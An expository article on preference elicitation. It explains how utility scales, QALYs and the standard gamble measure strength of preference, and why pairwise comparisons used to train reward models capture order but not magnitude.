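# Measuring how much people prefer one thing to another: standard gamble, time trade-off, willingness to pay, rating scales and preference-strength labels

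## What a choice between two options does not tell you

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want and how strongly they want it. Economists use it to value things that have no market price, health economists use it to compare treatments, and chatbot companies use it to learn which answers people like. The simplest question is a choice between two options. A person's choice shows which option she prefers, but not by how much. She may hardly have cared, or she may have thought the other option was terrible.

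Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example from the training of language models. One candidate model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer. A rival does slightly better on two other questions, where it tidies up spelling and style. The rival therefore wins two comparisons to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each bit of tidying 0.2, as in their illustration, the first model is far better. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no training procedure that uses only the winners of such comparisons can find the best available model for every preference a developer might have. Their proof concerns one judge with one set of preferences, so it does not depend on disagreement between people.

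Ordinal information gives the order of options from better to worse, but not the distances between them. Cardinal information gives the size of those differences, so that one can be called larger than another, or three times as large. Pairwise choices reveal only the order, but weighing gains against losses requires the size of the differences. This shortfall is called the cardinality gap. Measuring the differences for one person is a separate problem from comparing them between people. A method may measure one respondent's differences accurately and still give no reason to think that ten points on her scale equal ten points on her neighbour's.

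### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The vocabulary comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years of debate its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. Their test case was a loudness scale that Stevens had helped invent, and he replied to them in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). He argued that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

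An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, shows only order. Its numbers can be changed in any way that preserves their order, so 1, 2, 3 can become 1, 2, 300. Averages on such a scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, though Stevens conceded that psychologists computed them anyway and often got useful results.

An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. The only permissible change is to replace every number x with ax + b, where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does this with a = 1.8 and b = 32. It makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as warm as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 °F. The conversion does preserve ratios of differences. The rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice the rise from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

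A ratio scale also has a true zero. The only permissible change to its numbers is to multiply them all by the same positive constant, as when converting inches to feet, so "twice as long" is meaningful. Length, weight and duration are measured on ratio scales, but calendar dates are not.

Utility is a number, either ordinal or cardinal, that represents an option's place in a person's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), ordinal utilities exist for any finite list of options that a person can rank completely and without cycles. Ordinal utilities contain no information beyond that ranking.

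### One ranking, two sets of numbers

Suppose a woman looking for a flat ranks A above B above C. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit her ranking, but so do 1, 0.1 and 0. The agent then offers her a choice between B and a fair coin toss that decides whether she gets A or C. In the standard theory, a gamble's value is its expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 under either set of utilities, so she should take B if its utility is 0.9 and the coin toss if it is 0.1.

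Both sets of utilities are consistent with every choice she could make between two flats, so no number of such choices could distinguish them. They are still different utilities on an interval scale, because no transformation of the form ax + b turns one set into the other. Keeping A at 1 and C at 0 requires a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves B's value unchanged.

Her answer to the agent's offer therefore tells us more than another ranking would. If she prefers B to the coin toss, B lies more than halfway up from C to A. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, based cardinal utility on choices among lotteries. Such choices remain the usual basis, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a 1936 construction that does not use them. The meaning of a utility's size depends on the question used to obtain it. A utility from lotteries describes how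 she gambles over flats, but it may not measure how much better her life would go in one flat than in another.

A man with the opposite ranking, C above B above A, moves in with her, and they choose the flat with the highest sum of their utilities.

| Her utilities (A, B, C) | His utilities (A, B, C) | Sums (A, B, C) | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 1, 1.8, 1 | B |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 1 | 1, 0.2, 1 | A and C tie |
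| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | all three tie |
| 2, 1.8, 0 | 0, 0.1, 1 | 2, 1.9, 1 | A |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.2, 2 | 1, 1.1, 2 | C |

The rankings are the same in every row. B wins easily when both people find it nearly as good as their favourite, and comes last when both find it nearly as bad as the flat they like least. Their choices between gambles could show which of these is true. Such choices could not distinguish between the last three rows, because doubling all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, whether or not they involve gambles. The doubling does change who gets the preferred flat. Adding 5 to all of that person's utilities would raise every sum by 5 and so would not change the winner.

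The tie in the third row comes from a normalisation, a rule that fixes each person's scale, here by setting their worst option to 0 and their best to 1. This gives people a common unit by assuming that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone, which may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank three holidays alike and make the same choices among lotteries over them. For one of them the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true, while for the other they range only from bad to quite bad.

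### What a welfare estimate may need

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Utility may not measure it, because people's choices reflect habit, mistakes and concern for others as well as their own good. Even where utility measures welfare, an estimate may require the numbers to have three properties, and having one does not guarantee the others.

To judge whether a drug that relieves pain but causes nausea does a patient more good than harm, her doctor must compare the size of the benefit with the size of the harm for that patient. An interval scale is enough for this, because if one gain is at least as large as another on a person's scale, it stays so when every score x is replaced by ax + b, where a is positive (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*).

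If two patients want the only dose, the doctor needs to measure their preferences in a shared unit. Having such a unit is called interpersonal comparability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a ranking by total welfare makes sense if everybody's numbers have the same multiplier a, even if the constant b differs from person to person. Better measurement of each person separately does not provide a shared unit. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options on behalf of a group can meet a short list of modest conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator, if it uses only people's ordinal rankings. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains when each person's utility is cardinal, as long as utilities cannot be compared between people. How to justify such comparisons has long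 been disputed.

A meaningful zero matters when the question is whether an outcome is good for someone, not just better than an alternative. It also matters when the options differ in how many people exist. If one population has ten people and another has eleven, adding 5 to everyone's welfare raises the first total by 50 and the second by 55. This can reverse the ranking, so the ranking can depend on where zero is set. Some rules need only the zero. For example, a rule can count the people whose welfare falls below it, as simple poverty measures do, without measuring how far below it they are.

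### Why health economists needed magnitudes first

Health services faced these problems long before AI developers did. *Quantifying life* (MacKillop and Sheard, 2018) traces the British history through government archives and interviews. The National Health Service provides free care funded by general taxation, so it could not use prices to decide who got what care. From the late 1960s, organ transplants, kidney dialysis and an ageing population drove up its costs. A handwritten government memorandum from 1970 includes the remark that "the more people we keep alive, the more it will cost the service". Researchers had already begun to rank states of health by severity, and from the late 1960s they tried to put numbers on how undesirable each state was.

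Ranking two options does not show how much of one is worth giving up for the other. In 1986 the economist Alan Maynard drew attention to the large sums that hospitals spent on intensive care for newborn babies while thousands of patients, most of them elderly, waited for cheaper operations such as hip replacements. Everyone can agree that the babies are in greater danger, but a hospital cannot work out from that how many hip replacements it should give up to treat one more baby.

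*Problematic cost–utility analysis of interventions for behavior problems in children and adolescents* describes an early attempt to estimate how much better one outcome is than another. Klarman, Francis and Rosenthal compared kidney transplants with dialysis by counting the years of life each added, then treated the years after a transplant as 25% better in quality. On that estimate, eight years with a transplanted kidney count for as much as ten on dialysis.

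The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, came out of such work. It multiplies the years a person lives by the value of their state of health during those years. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version, which has two anchors, or reference outcomes with a fixed value: being dead counts as 0 and full health as 1. States that people consider worse than being dead can have negative values. Someone who lives four years in a state worth 0.75 and then two years in a state worth 0.5 has 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 QALYs. A treatment that let the same person spend all six years in full health would add two. Because QALYs are not specific to one disease, an analyst can use them to compare hepatitis treatment with a measles vaccination programme, which is impossible if one study counts cases of liver failure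 and the other counts cases of measles.

The QALY meets the three needs in different ways. Survey answers are supposed to supply the differences within a person. The zero comes from scoring dead as 0, so the years after death add nothing to the total. The shared unit comes from a value judgement that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it and however they gain it, which Turner and colleagues quote in its usual form, "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". That judgement is a decision about how to treat people, and it does not establish that a year of full health does each of them the same amount of good.

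### Five ways to ask how much

Health economists developed three main ways of obtaining the values. In a standard gamble, a respondent chooses between staying in a given state of health and taking a treatment that will either cure or kill them, and the researcher varies the odds until the two options seem equally good. In a time trade-off, the respondent says how many years of life they would give up to spend the remaining years in full health. With a rating scale, the respondent marks where a state belongs between two extreme states of health, for example on a line called a visual analogue scale. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, found 164 English-language articles on such measurements from 1966 to 1999. The time trade-off accounted for 40% of the uses, rating scales for 31% and the standard gamble for 29%.

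The other two formats are more common outside health. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give for an improvement. A preference-strength label is a rating, such as "slightly better" or "much better", that a person adds to a choice between two options, usually two chatbot answers.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Most training on human judgments uses none of these five methods and relies on plain choices. The usual procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), centers on a reward model, which scores an AI system's answers. People see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Engineers add a small layer to a language model so that it produces a single number for a prompt and an answer together. They then adjust the model over many pairs of answers until the chosen ones tend to score higher than the rejected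 ones. Later, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer i has the score r_i and answer j the score r_j, the probability that a person chooses i over j is

P(i over j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. For each pair, training reduces a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two points, so training adjusts the scores more in the second case.

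The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. The scores therefore have no meaningful zero, and an answer that scores higher than an answer to a different prompt is not necessarily better.

Each person recorded only which option they preferred, so the sizes of the differences between scores come from the formula. These differences look more like a cardinal measure, since a lead of two points is twice a lead of one, but the formula produces them by treating how often people choose an option as a sign of how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum object that people reject an obvious misspelling about as reliably as they reject dangerous medical advice, although the advice matters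 far more.

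## Can magnitude be inferred from how often people choose?

Reward models already produce scores whose differences have a size, so perhaps nobody needs a new kind of question to measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another. This argument relies on people being inconsistent. Suppose the woman looking for a flat compares A and B on many days. If she picks A 55% of the time, she probably finds them about equally good, but if she picks A 99% of the time, she probably thinks it is clearly better.

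### Inconsistency as a measure

The Bradley–Terry model makes this idea exact. Solving its formula for the difference in scores gives

r_i − r_j = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of choosing i over j. The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. If the woman picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, the differences are 1 and 2, so B lies two thirds of the way up from C to A. She never had to consider a gamble. Her choices can also contradict the model, which predicts that she will pick A over C 95% of the time. If she picks A only 80% of the time, the log-odds do not add up, and they cannot be distances on a single scale.

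Economists know this formula as the binary logit model. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that it identifies differences in utility only among options that the comparisons cover. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) criticize training on comparisons in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, but they accept that many repeated choices by one person would recover her utilities up to an added constant, if she chooses as the model assumes.

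Whitfill and Slocum note that reward-model datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair of answers, and a single choice does not reveal a frequency. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, argue that ordinary training still captures some magnitude. The training penalty is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimises its expected penalty by predicting the true probability of each choice. If those probabilities follow Bradley–Terry, training pushes the score differences towards their true values. Neural networks also tend to give similar answers similar scores, so one comparison on each of a thousand similar pairs can substitute for a thousand comparisons of the same pair.

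If a network could fit every pair separately, it could always lower the penalty by widening the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and the gaps would grow without limit. The network's smoothness prevents this, but it also means that the size of a gap depends partly on the network and not only on the people choosing.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ordinary Bradley–Terry training on artificial data with known utilities. The correlation between the sizes of the true and learned utility differences was clearly above zero, which shows that the mechanism can work. But the conditions with noise built in the disputed assumption that choosers make more mistakes when two items are close in utility. In the condition without noise, the choices showed only which item had the higher utility, so the information about magnitude had to come from the smoothness of the utility function.

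Kaufmann and colleagues also argue that chatbots trained this way would perform badly if the learned differences were arbitrary. This is weaker evidence, because developers often judge chatbots by further pairwise comparisons, and a model can win those without getting the sizes of the differences right. They regard the implicit signal as indirect and possibly weak, and their method adds other signs of preference strength, such as response times. They also note that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, nothing in the data puts the two sets of scores on a common scale.

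### When frequency and importance come apart

In Whitfill and Slocum's example, people almost always reject both the obvious misspelling and the dangerous medical advice. Part of the problem is that choice rates near 100% have little room to rise, so large differences are very hard to measure even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Under that model, people choose the better option 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to detect that people choose the worse option 5 times in 100,000 rather than 7 times in 1,000.

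More repetition would eventually solve that problem, but it would not help if the frequency of mistakes measures something other than importance. People reliably reject the misspelling because it is easy to see. A subtle error in a drug dose could do far more harm, but if nearly all the annotators miss it, they will split about evenly between two otherwise similar answers, and the log-odds will be close to zero. In such cases the frequency reflects how noticeable a difference is, and the formula would use it as a measure of how much the difference matters. The inference is more plausible for the two flats, if the woman knows both well and wavers because she likes them about equally. To avoid relying on this inference, Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for their willingness to pay.

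### The proof that winners are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result (Theorem 4.1) concerns datasets in which each record contains a prompt, two responses and which one the developer prefers. It holds for any number of records.

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, a medical question and a request to polish a cover letter. Model 1 does better on the medical question and model 2 on the letter. One developer, a health service, cares ten times as much about the medical question, while the other, a company selling a writing tool, cares ten times as much about the letter. They agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they produce identical records. Given the same records and the same two models, an algorithm must return the same model to both developers. Model 1 would be the wrong choice for the writing company, and model 2 would be wrong for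 the health service. Collecting more records cannot help, because those would be identical too.

Whitfill and Slocum's proof assumes that the developer's preferences over models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, which are the standard conditions for expected utility. Under these conditions, a model's value is a sum over prompts. The proof also requires a trade-off between prompts, because the weights would not matter if one available model were best on every prompt. Such trade-offs arise in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall penalty fell, but it rose on 27% of the examples.

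The proof also assumes that every record matches the developer's true preference, so as stated it does not cover noisy choices. If both developers instead chose as Bradley–Terry predicts, with utilities that include the weights, the health service would pick the better medical response more reliably than the writing company would. Their datasets would then differ, and the proof would fail. Whitfill and Slocum also show that a developer's utilities over responses are fixed except for one multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. Enough noisy choices would determine the utilities to the same extent.

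This solution works only if importance affects noise in the same way on every prompt. In a logistic model, the probability of choosing the better response is 1 / (1 + e^(−bd)), where d is the difference in utility and b depends on how easily people can judge that prompt. We can infer only the product bd from the frequencies. If one prompt matters twice as much as another but is twice as hard to judge, so b is half as large, the frequencies are the same for both. The two developers could then produce the same noisy data while wanting different models. Noise therefore gets around the theorem only if someone knows how b varies from prompt to prompt.

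### Why pooling people loses information

The developer in the theorem is a single judge, but reward-model datasets mix choices from many people. Gölz and colleagues study this case under assumptions that favour using choice frequencies. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses x over y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). β is the same for everyone and sets how closely choices follow utility. When β is near 0, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the response they prefer. They also assume an unlimited number of comparisons.

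Average utility still cannot be inferred in general, because the curve that turns utility differences into choice probabilities is S-shaped. It flattens at both ends, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes a person's chance of choosing an option. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which an option benefits 70% of users by 1 and harms the other 30% by a larger amount. If the harm is 4, average utility is −0.5, yet users choose the option over doing nothing in 51.7% of comparisons. If the harm is 100, average utility falls to −29.3, but users still choose the option in 51.2% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices gives the option a positive score in both cases.

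Under some simplifying assumptions about the data, Aouad and colleagues show that the standard fit produces a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the variance of her choices, so users who are unsure get the most weight, and users whose preferences are so strong that they always make the same choice get almost none.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of people who each follow Bradley–Terry does not follow Bradley–Terry, so no single set of scores can reproduce everyone's choices. With unlimited data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons that each response wins against the alternatives in the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users strongly want a long summary, a third strongly want a short one, and a third slightly prefer a medium one.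 The medium summary has the lowest average utility but wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, so DPO ranks it first.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the annotators saw. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses. Raising its share to 4% reverses the Borda ranking of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed.

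### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion. This is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained model, for the population of users where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half the average utility they could have had.

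They prove that if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. The proof constructs a population whose choices reveal nothing. Take β = 4.6, which means that a user picks a response worth 0 to her over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Let 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits the population 50–50, so the data look the same whichever response is the special one. Its average utility is 0.023, while every other response averages only 0.0098. A method that cannot find it gets less than half of the available utility, and D is about 2.34.

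The bounds differ between methods, partly because developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from the model they started with. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual procedure for training with a reward model. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in pairwise comparisons.

| Method | Distortion if the chatbot can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to its starting model |
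|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D | at least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | more than D, at most D² | can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of sampling pairs |

The exponential result depends on an unusual set-up in which nearly all comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted scores are accurate for those comparisons but can misrank the two responses the chatbot actually has to choose between. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the responses compared and those the starting model gives. When both come from the same distribution, they find that RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. RLHF therefore need not fail badly when users' preferences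 differ, although some loss remains possible under any method.

D also depends on how noisy people's choices are. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that D grows like β/2 as β rises and approaches 1 as β falls towards 0. If people always choose the option they prefer, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. When β is close to 0, people choose almost at random and the S-shaped curve is close to a straight line over the whole range of utilities, so adding up choices comes close to adding up utilities.

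These are worst cases, and distortion may be lower in real populations. Brodkey and colleagues prove that distortion can approach 1 within a group whose members share a favourite response. They also simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as true utilities. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group, and a method that tailors its responses to groups reduced this to 1.08.

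Aouad and colleagues show that if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that most people choose from a pair also has the higher average utility. Majority choices therefore give the order of the averages, but generally not their sizes. Recovering the relative sizes requires further assumptions, for example that utility is a linear function of known features of the responses.

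### Noise does not provide a common unit

Asking every user the same questions many times would avoid the pooling problem, because a researcher could then fit each person's choices separately. But the fit would still recover only the product of that person's β and utilities. Gölz and colleagues can speak of average utility because they assume one β for everyone and put all utilities on the same 0-to-1 scale. If two people differ in β, a researcher cannot tell from the log-odds whether one of them cares twice as much or answers twice as carefully. For example, a user who hurries through the questions will look nearly indifferent to everything, even if her preferences are strong.

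Inconsistency in a person's repeated choices can therefore give some information about the strength of her preferences as well as their order. If she chooses more consistently between B and C than between A and B, this suggests that she sees a larger difference between B and C. The inference holds only if her choices sometimes vary for both pairs, and if they vary because the options are close in value to her. It does not extend to comparing the strength of her preferences with another person's.

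## The standard gamble

The letting agent's coin toss could show only whether flat B lay more or less than halfway up from C to A. In a standard gamble, a researcher varies the odds until the woman finds B and the gamble equally good. Those odds show how far up B lies, provided she treats probabilities as expected utility theory assumes. Unlike a fit to choice frequencies, this method works even if she never makes mistakes.

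Health economists replace the flats with states of health. In a typical version, Van Osch (2007), in *The Construction of Health State Utilities*, asked 45 people to imagine having rheumatoid arthritis. A screen described its effects on their walking, self-care, daily activities, pain and mood. They could choose to live with it for certain for the rest of their life expectancy, or take a gamble that offered some chance of spending those years in optimal health and otherwise meant death within a week. They could also say that the options were equally good. A computer program changed the odds after each choice, narrowing the range from both sides until it found the odds at which the respondent considered the options equally good. A respondent might take the gamble at a 95% chance of health, refuse it at 70%, take it at 90%, refuse it at 80%, and find the options equally good at 85%.

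### From a probability to a value

Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, sets out the usual derivation. Let H(Q) be the value of a state of health Q, and G(T) the value of living for T years. He assumes that the utility of living T years in state Q is H(Q) × G(T). Death has a utility of 0, and H is 1 for full health. If p is the probability of full health at which the respondent is indifferent, expected utility gives

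H(Q) × G(T) = p × 1 × G(T) + (1 − p) × 0

and dividing both sides by G(T) leaves

H(Q) = p

The respondent who is indifferent at 85% therefore gives her arthritis a value of 0.85. G(T) cancels out, so this value does not depend on whether she cares less about distant years than about near ones. The derivation assumes that the state is no worse than death, so states worse than death need a different gamble.

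Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such utilities exist for anyone whose preferences among gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that for any state between death and full health, some value of p makes her indifferent between that state and the gamble. Independence means that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so they form an interval scale.

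The answer also gives the largest risk of death that the respondent would accept for a cure, which is 1 − p. If she would accept a 15% risk of death to cure arthritis and a 5% risk to cure a milder illness, arthritis is three times as far below full health on her scale, though this does not by itself show that it is three times as bad to live with.

### Risk and strength of preference

Suppose someone finds three oranges for certain as good as a 50–50 gamble between eight oranges and none. The gamble yields four oranges on average, so economists would normally call her risk-averse. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, point out that she may have no particular feelings about risk. Going from none to three oranges may matter as much to her as going from three to eight. Or she may value every orange equally and dislike gambling. Her choice is the same in both cases, so a researcher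 would calculate the same utility from it.

Dyer and Sarin therefore distinguish the utility function, which explains a person's choices among gambles, from what they call a measurable value function, which gives the strength of the person's preferences among outcomes that are certain. Both are interval scales, but they can differ. Suppose a patient's utility under risk is the square root of her strength of preference, with both running from 0 for death to 1 for full health. A state she places exactly halfway between death and full health then gets 0.71 in a standard gamble, and one she places at 0.72 gets 0.85. The gamble would rank her health states correctly but give the wrong distances between them.

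Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether utilities derived from gambles measure strength of preference. *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (Wakker, 1994) traces the history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote about differences in utility, but added in a footnote that they did so "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion". Arrow denied in 1951 that utilities from gambles measured any intrinsic amount of good in an outcome. Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook listed as a fallacy the belief that these utilities measure strength of preference. Daniel Ellsberg agreed. Dyer and Sarin explain that the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk, so they don't connect strength of preference to choices among gambles.

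William Baumol put the objection most bluntly in a 1958 article quoted by Econlib. He wrote that the von Neumann–Morgenstern index was "just an ordinal measure" in the sense that earlier economists had in mind. The distances between utilities are meaningful because the utilities, when averaged, have to reproduce a ranking of gambles. But they still represent only a ranking, even though it includes gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes.

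John Harsanyi, who added up such utilities to measure social welfare, argued that a person's preferences among gambles should depend only on how strongly she feels about the outcomes. According to Dyer and Sarin, this requires a condition that is not among the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The condition is that how she compares the differences between outcomes in one possible future must not depend on what she would get in the others.

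Wakker defends a single concept of utility in another way. He compares it to mass, which became central to physics only when different ways of measuring it gave the same result. He thinks much of the apparent gap between utility with and without risk arises because people distort probabilities. If a theory accounts for that distortion separately, the utility that remains may also apply to outcomes that are certain. He admits that the evidence for the theory he favours was not yet very convincing.

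The dispute is hard to settle because strength of preference without risk is hard to observe. Dyer and Sarin concede that a researcher who asks people to rate it directly cannot check their answers against any choice. Comparing the gamble with these ratings is therefore a useful test only for someone who trusts the ratings. Anyone else has little reason to think the gamble has missed anything, but also no independent evidence that it measures more than behaviour under risk.

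### Why it became the gold standard

Many health economists did not think they had to settle this dispute. Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, summarises the argument of George Torrance, who helped to establish the method. Medical decisions nearly always involve risk, expected utility is the leading theory of decisions under risk, and the standard gamble follows directly from its axioms, while time trade-offs and rating scales do not. On this view, the gamble is the gold standard because it measures what a rational medical decision requires, including the patient's attitude to risk.

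Bleichrodt accepts expected utility as a guide to which treatments a health service should provide, but he thinks the argument confuses choosing a treatment, which depends on how people ought to decide, with interpreting a respondent's answer, which depends on how she actually decided. The equation H = p holds only if she followed expected utility when she answered, and decades of experiments show that people often do not. Two of the best-documented departures, probability weighting and loss aversion, both tend to make the answers too high.

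### Probability weighting

Probability weighting means that people do not respond to probabilities in proportion to their size. They typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, replaces a probability p of a gain with the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ = 0.61 for gains from 25 people's responses to gambles over money.

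For the respondent who is indifferent at p = 0.85, the top of this fraction is 0.85^0.61 = 0.906. The sum in the brackets is 0.906 + 0.314 = 1.220, which becomes 1.385 when raised to the power 1/0.61. The weight is 0.906 / 1.385, or about 0.65. If she weights probabilities in this way and otherwise follows the theory, she gives full health a weight of 0.65 and death the remaining 0.35, although the risk of death is only 15%. In that case, the true value of her arthritis is 0.65, but the researcher recorded 0.85 because she demanded an 85% chance of success, which felt to her like much less.

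Under the formula, people give too much weight to probabilities below about 0.35 and too little to those above it. Most answers to standard gambles are well above 0.35, so the bias is usually upward. For a very bad state with a stated p of 0.20, the bias would be downward, since w(0.20) is 0.26.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion means that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. People judge gains and losses against a reference point, often their present situation. Oliver cites Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people generally accept a 50–50 bet only if they could win at least twice as much as they could lose.

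In a standard gamble, the respondent may treat the state she would have for certain as her reference point. A cure is then a gain of 1 − H, and death is a loss of H. If she gives losses λ times the weight of gains, she is indifferent when

p × (1 − H) = λ × (1 − p) × H

which gives

H = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

If λ is 1, this reduces to H = p. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25, which means a stated p of 0.85 implies an H of 0.72. Without loss aversion, the respondent would accept the gamble at a 72% chance of success, but she wants 85% because the possible loss of her life counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

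Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, combines the two effects. The formula becomes H = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)), where w⁺ is the weight for gains and w⁻ is the weight for losses, which uses a γ of 0.69. The table shows what each version gives for several answers.

| Stated p | Value if people only weight probabilities | Value if people are only loss-averse | Value if both apply |
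|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The values in the last column depend on the reference point. To identify it, Van Osch asked her respondents to think aloud. When they described one outcome as a gain or loss from another, they started from the certain state of illness in 52% of cases, from the healthy outcome in 45.5% and from death in 2.5%. Her respondents were mostly describing an imaginary illness, so many understandably started from good health. But someone who starts from good health sees every outcome as a loss or as no change, and the formula for that case turns a stated 0.85 into 0.78, compared with 0.57 for someone who starts from the illness.

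Van Osch also counted how often people mentioned each outcome of the gamble together with its probability. They mentioned death more often than health, and those who focused relatively more on death gave higher values, with a correlation of 0.40.

### Comparing one gamble with another

If the standard gamble measured a fixed property of a person's preferences, other gambles about the same health state should give the same number. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues tested this with 65 economics students in Murcia (*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, 2007). The students answered a different type of gamble in each of five sessions, held at least a week apart. The gambles covered two health states, one of which involved some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain, and moderate anxiety or depression.

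In a standard gamble over 38 years of life, the median student valued this state at 0.72. In another session, students compared a 35% chance of 38 years in the state with a chance r of 38 years in full health. Both options otherwise led to death. Expected utility implies that r = 0.35 × H, where H is the value of the state, so a value of 0.72 should have produced an r of about 0.25. The median r was 0.17, which gives a value of 0.49. The largest gap between any two types of gamble was 0.39, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

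Changing only the number of years also changed the standard gamble's results, although the derivation implies that p should not depend on T. The median p rose from 0.58 over 13 years to 0.68 over 24 and 0.72 over 38. This could mean that people care more about staying alive when they have more years to lose, in which case one number cannot describe the state for every length of life.

Oliver tested consistency by chaining, which means valuing an outcome through a gamble that does not include death and then linking the answer to a gamble that does. Researchers use chaining for mild or temporary illnesses, since few people would risk death to cure them. To keep the questions simple, Oliver described every outcome as a number of years in full health, with 40 years as the best. His 30 respondents were students and graduates.

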